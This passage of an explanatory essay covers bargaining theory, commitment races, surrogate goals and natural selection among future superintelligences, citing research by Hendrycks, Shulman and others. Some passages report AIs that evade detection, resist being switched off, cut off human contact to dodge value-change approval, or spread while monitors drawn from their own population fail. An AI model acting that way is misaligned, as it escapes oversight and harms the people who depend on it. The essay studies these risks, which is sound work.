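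Finally, somebody has to give up resources first. Suppose that A and B have 50 units each and hand them over to the successor 5 at a time. If A withholds its first transfer and B doesn't, A has 50 units against B's 45. With a decisiveness of 1, A would have a 53% chance of winning a war against B, barely above the 50% it had before. With a decisiveness of 10, its chance would be 74%, which might tempt it to attack. Transfers of half a unit would reduce the 74% to about 53%, so A and B could make cheating unprofitable by transferring resources in small steps.

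Merging in small steps does not protect the two founders from a faulty successor. After six full rounds, the successor has 60 units and the founders have 40 between them. Cheating by either founder now matters much less, but neither can reverse the merger if the successor turns out to have the wrong goals. They have to finish checking it before it holds half of the total.

### Is a complete merger the end of a multipolar world?

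Five superintelligences would become four powers if two of them merged, and a singleton if all of them did. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses the second possibility under the heading "Unification by treaty". Dai thinks that AIs might keep merging voluntarily until only one was left, because each merger would save the resources spent on dealing with a rival.

Dai is less sure about minds that cannot build a common successor and have to rewrite themselves to share one goal. Such minds might need a trusted third party to confirm that each has really done so. When only two groups remain, there is no third party, and the process may stop. A jointly built enforcer could do this instead, but the groups would first have to trust each other enough to build it.

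The powers can form a singleton without merging their goals. Bostrom stresses that a singleton may contain many independent agents with different aims, as a liberal democracy does, and that a superintelligent one might only enforce a few rules quietly. But an enforcer that could only stop attacks on data centres would not meet his definition if the powers could still reject its decisions about anything else.

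*freeing thucydides* predicts that such limited agreements would soon lead to larger ones, until a single AI controlled all military force. If the powers found a settlement that all of them could accept, each would rather make it permanent than risk a later challenge. Such a settlement could last forever, because the AI would not die and would have no rivals. It would also preserve the distribution of power that existed when the parties signed it.

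An expiry date would make mistakes easier to correct. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, and Forethought thinks this may have made agreement possible, since nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. Superintelligences could similarly divide only the resources they expected to use in the next 20 years. But in the final year they would have no future dealings to lose, which removes one reason to cooperate. If they all know this, they also have less reason to cooperate the year before, and they may start racing for a stronger position long before the agreement ends.

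## Does strength decide how the gains are divided?

Superintelligences that never fought would still have to choose among the many deals that both sides prefer to war. In the earlier example, the resource is worth 1, and a war over it is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so both would accept any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8. B would get 0.4 at one end of this range and only half that at the other.

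### Nash's split and the odds of war

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash looked for a rule that any two rational bargainers could accept. The rule should never pick a deal when another would be better for both sides. It should treat the two sides alike if their positions are alike, and pick the same deal whatever units each side uses to measure its satisfaction. Removing options it would not have chosen should not change its choice. The only rule that meets all four conditions picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal.

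Here the disagreement point is war. The gains from avoiding it always add up to 0.2, so their product is largest when each side gains 0.1. If d_A and d_B are what war would leave each side, A's share is

(1 + d_A − d_B)/2

In the example this is 0.7, the same as A's chance of winning the war. The two numbers match whenever both sides would lose the same amount by fighting. Peaceful bargaining would then divide things as war would on average, and the two sides would keep what war would have destroyed.

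How closely shares follow strength therefore depends on how decisive force is. Under the contest function with a decisiveness of 1, a power with 70% of the total strength wins 70% of fights and gets 70% of the resource. With a decisiveness of 2, it wins 84% of fights and gets 84% of the resource.

The parties' preferences also affect their shares. Suppose B values a share at its square root, while A values every extra unit equally. A then gets 81%, because a small share already satisfies B fairly well and B has less to gain by holding out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building AIs that would be content with a modest share, because such AIs would have less reason to attack. Under Nash's rule, they would also get worse terms from a greedier rival.

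### Threats

In the 1950 model, the disagreement point is fixed. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) lets each side first commit to what it will do if the talks fail. The two sides then divide the gains as before. A's share rises with d_A − d_B, so A picks the threat that maximizes this difference and B picks the one that minimizes it.

| What happens if talks fail | A gets | B gets | A's share of a deal |
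|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary war | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| A war that leaves B nothing | 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The same, but it also costs A another 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B destroys everything | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A more destructive weapon improves A's terms as long as it would hurt B more than A. Both sides may therefore spend heavily on weapons they never expect to use. A would give up to a tenth of the whole resource for the weapon in the second row.

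In the last row, B's ability to destroy everything gets it half of the resource, although it would probably lose an ordinary war. A superintelligence with far fewer computers than its rival might still be able to wreck a power grid that both depend on. But B would rather fight for 0.2 than destroy everything and get nothing, so A has no reason to believe B's threat unless B can bind itself to carry it out.

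### Patience instead of strength

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, describes negotiations in which nobody can fight. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player either accepts or rejects the offer and makes the next one. Delay is the only cost, so the proposer offers just enough to make waiting pointless. If the players' discount factors per round are δ_A and δ_B and A goes first, A keeps

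(1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A δ_B)

With discount factors of 0.99 for A and 0.9 for B, A's share is about 0.92. We can check this by considering what happens if B rejects the offer. B can keep only about 0.092 in the next round, because A would refuse anything less than 0.99 × 0.917 = 0.908. For B, 0.092 in the next round is worth 0.083 now, which is what A offers. Going first matters little, since A gets about 0.91 even if B makes the first offer. Two equally patient players with discount factors close to 1 split the pie almost evenly.

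In another version of the model, each player loses a fixed amount for every round of delay. Rubinstein proves that if the first proposer loses less per round than the other player, the proposer gets the whole pie, however small the difference.

A superintelligence that planned for millions of years would bargain very patiently, and it could exploit the hurry of a rival that feared destruction within the year. Faster thinking would make little difference. If A and B exchanged thousands of offers a second, both would lose less from each delay, but B would still lose about ten times as much as A, so A would get about 0.91 of the gains.

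Real powers could both bargain and fight, and how much strength matters then depends on how war might start. Suppose A and B are equally patient and exchange offers quickly. If every rejected offer carries a small risk of accidental war, the result approaches Nash's split, and A gets 0.7. If war starts only when one side chooses it, they would divide the resource equally, except that A can get 0.6 by fighting and so can insist on that much. B then gets 0.4, although it would win only 30% of wars. A gets no more than it would by fighting, so all the savings from peace go to B. If war were worth less than 0.5 to A, being stronger would not improve A's terms.

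### The advantage of committing first

A party that can bind itself may do well without being strong or patient. Suppose B redesigns itself so that it will fight unless it gets 0.39, and A learns this before making any commitment. A would get 0.61 by accepting and 0.6 by fighting, so it accepts. If B could also bind itself to destroy everything if refused, it could demand almost the whole resource.

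*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that the advantage of committing first could push AIs into a race to commit. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash. Kokotajlo describes agents that care only about consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and give in to any threat they believe.

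An AI can win this race even if it commits later than its rival, as long as it has not yet learned of the rival's commitment. An AI that studies its rival carefully may discover a commitment that it then has to adapt to, so each has a reason to commit before studying the other, even though both would do better if they learned more first.

Incompatible demands, like the 0.75 and 0.35 in the earlier example, are one likely result. DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that if it takes time to verify what a rival has done, both sides may lock in their demands before discovering that they clash. Each could add an escape clause that lowers its demand if the other's proves incompatible. But a rival that knew about the clause would demand more, so each might prefer an unconditional demand.

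One objection is that superintelligences would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that AIs would be under pressure to commit early, so they may make their commitments when they are less wise. He also thinks AIs could bind themselves more easily than people can, since they would only have to change their code. For example, an AI could quickly give itself a lifelong grudge, which is rare among humans. He is not certain that the problem is serious.

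A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that an AI could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until after making its own commitment. Within days, its author found a possibly fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from ending in disaster. Waiting to simulate a rival protects an AI from bullying but also makes a clash more likely, so some way of limiting the damage seems essential.

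### Changing goals to get a better deal

An AI can commit to a demand by changing what it wants. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents receive $100 only if they agree how to split it. An AI that has made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80 from a flexible opponent, but two such AIs will get nothing.

Suppose that two AIs with unaltered goals would take $50 each. An AI then gains by altering its goals if it thinks there is less than a 60% chance that its opponent has done so. If each AI alters its goals with 60% probability, neither can gain by behaving differently. The talks then fail 36% of the time, and each AI gets an average of $32.

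An AI would make such a change only if it expected the change to help it achieve its old goals. An AI that already dominated the world would have no reason to do so, since it would not need to care how others treated it.

An AI might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody would try it. But blackmail is hard to define. A rival who won't settle for less than $80 looks like a blackmailer, while a café that won't sell a coffee for less than $3.95 does not, even though both refuse to go below a minimum. An AI that defined blackmail too broadly might go to war over an ordinary offer.

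Repeated changes to an AI's goals could also turn it against what it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. The two become allies and agree to value both objects equally. They then meet a powerful AI that wants as many thumbtacks and as few paperclips as possible, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They might agree, because the extra thumbtacks from working together may now matter more to them than the loss of every paperclip. The first AI would then be working against the only thing it originally wanted. It could have prevented this by allowing later changes only if they also served its original goal.

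### Making a clash harmless

The parties could agree in advance to avoid the worst outcome, but this may lead to the same dispute. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob can either play a game of Chicken or accept $5 each. Whether the payment is better depends on how they would have played. If each expects the other to swerve, and winning is worth more than $5, both will turn the money down.

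A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however they would have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each lets a trusted negotiator decide whether to send an army and demand the desert, or to give it up and defend only the country's own territory. In each pair of payoffs, Aliceland's comes first.

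| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries can instead agree not to raise armies and to require their negotiators to treat a clash of demands as if it were still as bad as war. The negotiators face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, neither country has an army to fight with, so each actually gets 1 instead of −3.

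If each negotiator would demand the desert a quarter of the time, war would break out in 1 case out of 16, and each country would get 0.75 on average. Under the new instructions, each would get 1 on average. The countries don't need to know how often the negotiators would clash, because the change never makes either country worse off.

Superintelligences could do something similar by simulating a war. DiGiovanni suggests that they could make their usual demands and accept the result of the simulation if those demands clash. Like Powell's lottery, this would spare both sides the damage of a war but leave the loser armed. A realistic simulation might also require both sides to reveal secret weapons.

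A more basic problem is that simulating a war instead of fighting it could encourage AIs to demand more. An AI might demand 60% because it expects a simulation, when it would have demanded only 50% in the face of a real war. Its rival would have a good reason to refuse the scheme. DiGiovanni considers a rule that an AI's demand must be the same whether or not its rival takes part. But an AI could follow this rule by demanding 60% in both cases, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that its rival would refuse. Researchers have not settled whether the rule should exclude this too.

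Verification may be easier. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards, which would suit AIs that cannot read each other's goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, build on this idea with token games. The players first agree what they will really do for each combination of moves, then write down their moves and reveal them together.

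In one example, two players of Chicken each lose 9 if both dare, while every other outcome gives them 6 in total. Each writes down a move, but they agree never to crash, whatever they write. If both write "dare", they take an outcome worth 6 in total and pay 24 to an outside bettor, which leaves each of them 9 down, as a crash would have. They sell the bettor the right to this payment beforehand and share the price. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the payment falls due one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67.

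A third superintelligence could be the bettor, but it would then profit if the other two clashed. The proof assumes that the bettor can't influence the players, which would be hard to guarantee among superintelligences.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several schemes on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Letting the players in a token game pay each other made safe improvements available much more often. But it also tended to make agreeing on which improvement to use harder, because payments can shift the benefits from one player to the other.

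### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working there, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose A often threatens to destroy data centres worth 0.3 to B. B gives in 90% of the time, and A carries out the threat the other 10%, so B loses an average of 0.03 per threat to destruction. B could build a successor that also hates something harmless, such as a certain pattern on A's screens. If the successor gives in to threats to display the pattern as often as B gave in to threats of attack, and displaying it is slightly less bad for A than attacking, A will threaten to display the pattern instead. When the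 successor refuses, A will display the pattern and leave the data centres intact.

Under the plan, B still has to give in to threats as often as before, because otherwise A would go back to threatening the data centres. Miller and colleagues describe a version in which the attacks even help the victim. A paperclip-maximising AI makes itself hate green paperclips, so its enemies produce them to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips.

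DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. Developers could accidentally rule them out by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. However, even a narrow exception would give a misaligned AI a reason to cut off contact and present some other change as a surrogate goal.

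### When each side thinks it is fair

Two AIs can clash even if neither tries to exploit the other, because they may use different rules for dividing the gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an alternative to Nash's, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained from a deal. Suppose again that B values a share at its square root and A values every unit equally. Nash's rule gives A 80.8% of the resource, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 80.3%. If A insists on the first rule and B on the second, their demands add up to 100.5% of the resource. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves to punish bullies, with each using a different one of these rules to decide what counts as bullying. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

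Clifton raises the concern that developers working separately could give their AIs different bargaining norms, each reasonable on its own. More intelligence might not remove the difference. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues note that there may be no single rational way to bargain, and that even extremely capable agents could start from different assumptions or reason differently with limited computing power.

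The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that an agent should sometimes accept an offer it considers unfair, but not often enough for the other side to profit from making it. In the simpler case where both sides value every unit equally, if A considers 0.3 fair for B but B insists on 0.35, A's acceptance would give B 0.15 more than war instead of 0.1 more. If A accepts with a probability just below two thirds and otherwise fights, B can expect slightly less than it would get by asking for 0.3. B then has no reason to keep bluffing, but if its demand is sincere, there is still almost a two-thirds chance of peace. If the two sides disagree only by the half-point gap between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, A could accept about 97% of the time.

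The rule deters only rivals that know about it when they choose their demands. A rival that had already bound itself to a demand because it expected a softer opponent would make that demand anyway. And a 3% chance of war between superintelligences is still frightening.

Renegotiation could remove the remaining risk. In an example from DiGiovanni, A demands a 50% say in the values of a shared successor, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. If both use renegotiation, they still make these demands, but any clash leads to a fight for control without doomsday devices.

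*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which agents would choose a stronger kind of renegotiation, which leaves neither worse off than if it had given in completely. A would get at least 20%, and B at least 50%. Both minimums can always be met, because when the demands add up to more than 100%, the minimums add up to less. B also has no reason to demand even more, provided that A never agrees to a fallback that B would prefer to giving in. The result assumes that each agent can verify how the other would have behaved in other circumstances, which may be much harder than checking what it actually did.

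In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Stefan Torges argues that developers should deal with these problems before they build such systems. Making each AI faithful to its developer would not be enough, because two faithful AIs can still fail to reach a deal. He also thinks developers cannot safely leave the problem to the AIs, and are better placed to solve it than AIs with more foresight would be. One plausible reason is that nobody yet knows which standard of fairness would favour which company, whereas superintelligences could work this out and insist on the standard that suited them.

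According to Torges, developers can build either separate but compatible systems or a single joint one. He thinks the joint system seems better for the world, but that developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones. Rival companies that kept their systems separate would not have to agree on what is fair. They could each build in the same procedure for handling incompatible demands and keep competing over everything else.

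## Would competition between superintelligences work like natural selection?

Superintelligences at peace would still compete for chips, energy and customers. If some goals made an AI grow faster than others, the AIs with those goals would gradually come to control most of the world's resources. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls this an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers.

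### What selection requires

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- variation, meaning that individuals differ
- inheritance, meaning that later individuals resemble earlier ones
- differential spread, meaning that some variants multiply faster than others

None of these conditions requires genes, so they can also apply to ideas or products. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as more websites stopped working in it, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

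The replicator equation describes how selection changes a population. If zᵢ is the share of all resources that variant i holds, fᵢ is its growth rate and f̄ is the average growth rate of the whole population, then

dzᵢ/dt = zᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The rate at which a variant's share changes equals its current share times the result of its growth rate minus the average growth rate. A variant can therefore grow and still lose share if it grows more slowly than average.

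Small differences in growth rate compound. Suppose two AIs start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a period, while the other spends a little on other aims and grows by 9.5%. After 200 periods, the first is about 2.5 times as large as the second and has 71% of their combined resources. After 1,000 periods, it is about 95 times as large and has 99%.

### What competition might favour

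Hendrycks argues that companies and armed forces will use whichever AIs work best, and that this selection will tend to make AIs selfish. By "selfish" he means behaving in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others. An AI can do this without intending to, just as a lion can. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males care for all cubs would not last long, because the genes of more violent lions would spread faster.

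In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AIs never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of AI can do everything the first can, and can also commit any profitable crime it expects to get away with, so it will generally do better. An AI that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks concludes that it isn't enough for some developers to build safe AIs, because others will build less scrupulous AIs that outcompete the safe ones.

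Having more options doesn't always help an AI compete. An AI that can't break its promises may get deals that a more flexible AI can't, because others have less reason to fear it. Honesty might be a bigger advantage among superintelligences that could inspect each other than it is among companies that can hide what they do. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where cheating is hard to detect.

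*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) as warning that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. Whales lost their feet when they no longer needed them, and consciousness might disappear from digital minds in the same way if unconscious programs did the same work more efficiently. Bostrom's remedy is a singleton that could change which traits succeed.

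### The race for empty space

On Earth, or even around the Sun, growth might not last long enough for a small difference in growth rates to decide the outcome. An economy that started from today's energy use and grew by 10% a period would need the Sun's entire output after about 320 periods. By then, the AI that reinvested everything and grew by 10% would be only about four times as large as the one growing by 9.5%. After that, an AI could keep growing only by taking resources from its rivals or by settling other stars.

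*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to settle other stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches ships to found new ones. Hanson assumes that colonists have different values, that each colony chooses its own strategy, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so whoever arrives first gets it.

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 ships and ten of them survive to found new colonies. The colonists could have left earlier with fewer ships, or flown faster and lost more of them, and still have had descendants. Those who did so would reach the next stars first. The leaders would keep getting faster until only one ship per colony survived on average, because anyone who went faster than that would die out. Let x be the distance between one colony and the next, T the time from founding one to founding the next, and G the average number of successors per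 colony. Whatever their ancestors wanted, the leaders end up with the strategy that makes their speed, x/T, as high as possible while keeping G at 1 or more.

The race could waste enormous amounts of resources. Colonists at the front value a trillion ordinary ships only as much as a million ships that can travel twice as far. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up, so few stay to use the resources that remain. Shulman calls this outcome particularly tragic because a more orderly expansion could have used the same resources to create lives worth living.

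The result depends on having many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that settlements in Hanson's model are close together, so selection has many chances to act. Crossing 100,000 light years in ten-light-year steps takes 10,000 generations, whereas ships sent directly to their final destinations need only one. If the original civilisation could launch all its ships itself, its values would face much less selection on the way.

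### Where would new variants come from?

Perry Metzger expected natural selection to continue indefinitely and compared getting rid of it to getting rid of gravity. He argued that selection happens wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) responds that we also need to ask how much selection there is.

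One way to measure it is with Price's equation, which says that the change in a trait's average value in each generation equals the covariance between the trait and fitness. A trait spreads only to the extent that it varies and that this variation affects growth. In the example of the two AIs, one reinvests 100% of its income and the other 95%, so the average is 97.5%. Selection raises this average by less than 0.006 percentage points during the first period.

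A summary of Yudkowsky's post lists the conditions for such small changes to add up. The link between the trait and fitness has to last for many generations, inheritance has to be accurate, new variants have to keep appearing, and much of the population has to be newly born at frequent intervals. Five superintelligences that lived for millions of years would meet few of these conditions.

Yudkowsky had earlier also listed frequent death, which frees up resources, as a condition for natural selection. Metzger (2004) replied in an email that many single-celled organisms evolve without having a limited lifespan. He also expected death to remain common, especially when less prepared beings met better prepared ones. He seems to be right that selection doesn't require death. In the example with growth rates of 10% and 9.5%, neither AI dies, but the faster-growing one still ends up with almost everything.

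Exact copying is a better reason to expect little evolution. Suppose an AI stores its goals in three places and goes with the majority when the copies disagree. If each copy of a digit has a one in a million chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a trillion. Assadi adds that AIs don't have to age or die, so they can avoid the changes in values that come when a new generation takes over. An AI whose goals had drifted might also restore an earlier version of itself.

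If five superintelligences each preserved their original goals exactly, competition could still shift resources among them, but it could never produce a goal that none of them had at the start. This kind of selection would be much less open-ended than biological evolution, which can turn fish into giraffes. It would still be dangerous if one of the five wanted only to grow, because selection could favour that one without any new variant arising.

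Superintelligences would also have reasons to change. Hendrycks imagines AIs that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, with the least constrained ones improving fastest and drifting furthest from their original purpose. But unlike a mutation, a modification chosen by an intelligent designer isn't random. *Should we expect the future to be good* discusses an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that if each generation creates the next according to its own values, those values should disproportionately influence what the next generation is like.

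This works only if designers can be careful without falling too far behind. Shulman describes emulations living so close to subsistence that they could not afford to survive if they fell behind. Competition could force them to adopt a change that made them more productive, even if it might also drive them mad or alter their values. A superintelligence with plenty of resources would be under less pressure. But if checking each new version of itself reduced its growth from 10% to 9.5%, caution would slow it as much as the other aims did in the first example.

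### Values that can wait

An AI can grow as fast as possible without wanting growth for its own sake. For example, an AI that wants to fill the galaxy with gardens can reinvest everything for 1,000 periods and plant the gardens afterwards. During those periods, it grows as fast as a rival that wants only to expand.

An AI's willingness to grow its resources before pursuing its goal depends on its discount factor. If its resources grow by 10% a period and its discount factor is 0.99, waiting one period multiplies their value to it by 1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089, so it prefers to wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, the result is 0.99, so it would rather pursue its goal now and would fall behind. This kind of competition favours patient AIs, which can have almost any goal.

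The same reasoning weakens Hanson's conclusion. Instructions about what to do after the race would take up very little of a ship's memory. If they slowed the ship by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years. The race for new territory also eventually ends, because the expansion of the universe moves distant galaxies out of reach. After that, colonists would gain nothing by burning the remaining resources for extra speed. But they would still need to defend what they had, and an AI that had to use all its resources for defence might never plant its gardens.

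An AI that cares about living people can't wait until the race is over to spend resources on them, because they need food every day. How much this slows its growth depends on whether it gives them a fixed share of its resources or a fixed amount. If it gives them 0.5% of whatever it has each period, its growth rate falls from 10% to 9.5% per period, and after 1,000 periods a rival that gives nothing is 95 times as large. If it instead gives them the same amount each period, equal to 0.5% of its starting resources, the gap levels off with the AI only about 5% smaller than the rival. Selection therefore puts much less pressure on an AI that merely keeps people alive and comfortable than on one that shares its growing wealth with them.

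### Breeding instead of natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) agree with Hendrycks that the market keeps successful AIs and discards unsuccessful ones, but they don't think this has to make AIs selfish. A forum version of the paper calls Lewontin's conditions a bare minimum for natural selection and uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to separate typical cases from marginal ones. Cases differ, for example, in how accurately individuals copy themselves and in whether small changes to a design have small effects on its success.

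Boudry and Friederich compare the development of AI to domestication. Dog breeders have long avoided breeding from animals that bite, so dogs are friendlier than wolves even though the two share ancestors. Developers can likewise discard AIs that deceive or disobey them. Selection made the lions in Hendrycks's example violent because killing cubs gave them more offspring, but an AI company would more likely respond to violence by deleting the whole line of AIs.

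However, breeders can select only for what they can see. Hendrycks notes that people reward an AI for saying what they *think* is true, so training may favour AIs that tell people what they want to hear. Domestication also needs someone in charge, so it can influence the goals of the first superintelligences, but if they escape their developers' control, nobody will be left to breed them. At most, each superintelligence could breed its own helpers.

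### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Shulman expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for a shared aim. Their main advantage is that they can delete copies freely. A superorganism could save an emulation when it is rested and focused, start a fresh copy for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might make emulations several times as productive at such work. A superorganism could also train thousands or even millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the others.

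An emulation that feared death would refuse to take part. But if wages had fallen to the cost of running an emulation, a superorganism with even a modest advantage could outbid such emulations for the computers they needed to survive.

Although Shulman writes about copies of human minds, most of the argument applies to any software. A superintelligence may never get tired, but it would still gain by testing many versions of itself and deleting the failures. Selection could therefore produce complete loyalty within each group of copies while leaving competition between groups as harsh as before. This loyalty is still selfish in Hendrycks's sense, because a copy that dies to help identical copies helps its own information spread.

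Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. In Shulman's example, two powers can each destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals who care about their own survival would be horrified by a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat the loss as routine, because it could make new copies as soon as it had rebuilt its hardware. If it doubled in size every three weeks, it would recover in about ten weeks. In the bargaining model of war, the superorganism would lose less by fighting, which narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war.

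The same loyalty could help enemies keep a treaty. Shulman proposes inspection teams made up of copies from each side, running inside a program that all sides can examine. Any member could warn the outside world of a violation, but only in short public messages with no room for a hidden code. The program would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so they could not accumulate secrets useful for an attack. Shulman thinks superorganisms could extend this system until it formed a singleton, and would want to do so to escape competition themselves.

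### Agreements that stop the contest

Assadi identifies three things that could keep competition from determining the future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage, independent powers could agree not to use them, or defence could be so strong that each power could ignore what the others did. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no world government forms, a 50% chance that agreements then fail, and a 50% chance that defence then has no strong advantage. If competition always prevails when all three are missing, the chance that it determines the future is at least 12.5%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, but argues that nobody can dismiss the possibility without being very confident about at least one of the three.

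Agreements don't always need a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along by one each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of greedy and restrained settlers will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Superintelligences could coordinate through treaties or by merging their goals, but they would have to do so before their ships were too far apart to enforce an agreement.

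An agreement can survive for a while even if one power stays outside it. Suppose the members hold 99% of all resources and grow by 9.5% a period because they have agreed to spend some of their income on aims other than growth. A holdout that starts with the remaining 1% and grows by 10% a period needs about 1,000 periods to catch up, so the members have plenty of time to respond. If the agreement slows the members' growth to 8%, the holdout catches up after about 250 periods.

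Rapid technological change may also weaken selection, because a trait that gives an advantage may soon become useless. Assadi thinks this may be why modern societies can keep so many practices that seem to disadvantage them. If so, selection might become strongest after progress slows, when the same traits stay advantageous for a very long time.

### Penalties and the tipping point

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how strong penalties must be to stop AIs that take everything from replacing AIs that share with people. The paper is mainly about bargaining between people and AI, but in one of its models, two variants of AI grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned AIs leave people a share x, and misaligned AIs leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources.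 Aligned AIs keep 1 − x, while misaligned ones keep 1 − σq on average. Misaligned AIs spread if the expected penalty, σq, is smaller than x, the share that aligned AIs give away.

Suppose aligned AIs give away 0.1, monitors catch 30% of misaligned AIs, and the penalty is half of their resources. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is more than 0.1, so the misaligned AIs die out. But if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, and only the aligned ones do their job, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads:

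| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of detection | Aligned AIs keep | Misaligned AIs keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| One third | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One half | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.925 |

Misaligned AIs die out below a tipping point of one third and take over above it. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. This might be difficult with superintelligences, since people may not be able to understand what they are monitoring.

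If one company's model runs a third of all AI systems, a single faulty update could bring misaligned AIs to the tipping point overnight. Detection may also get worse as AIs become better at hiding what they do. In this example, if the initial chance of detection fell below 0.2, even a single misaligned AI could start to spread.

In a simulation with five AI variants, Mohseni starts with 80% of the population almost perfectly aligned and 1% completely unaligned. The AIs then become steadily more capable and less dependent on people. If the mix of variants stays fixed, people on average become worse off than they were before AI about 75% of the way through. With slow selection among the variants, this happens at 68%, and with fast selection at 29%. Mohseni chose the numbers as an illustration, so the results show how much the speed of selection can matter, but not when people would become worse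 off.

One generous superintelligence may not be enough to protect people. In another of Mohseni's models, several AIs care about people to different degrees, and each would rather let another AI provide for them. The most caring AIs give the most and therefore grow more slowly. If any AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to the amount they need to be as well off as they were before AI, or lower.

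The invasion model assumes that aligned AIs always give away the same share. If people needed only a fixed amount and the economy doubled, that share would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. With the same monitors and penalties, misaligned AIs would then have to make up two thirds of the population, instead of one third, before they could take over.

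## What would the strong leave to those who cannot resist?

Penalties protect people only while somebody can impose them. People, and AIs much weaker than a superintelligence, might one day be unable to punish or resist anyone. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, model a world in which the strong take what they want.

### When nothing stops the strong from taking

In the jungle model, everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and anyone can take anything from a weaker party without using up any resources. But each party can consume only a limited amount. The strongest therefore takes the goods it likes best, the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down to the weakest.

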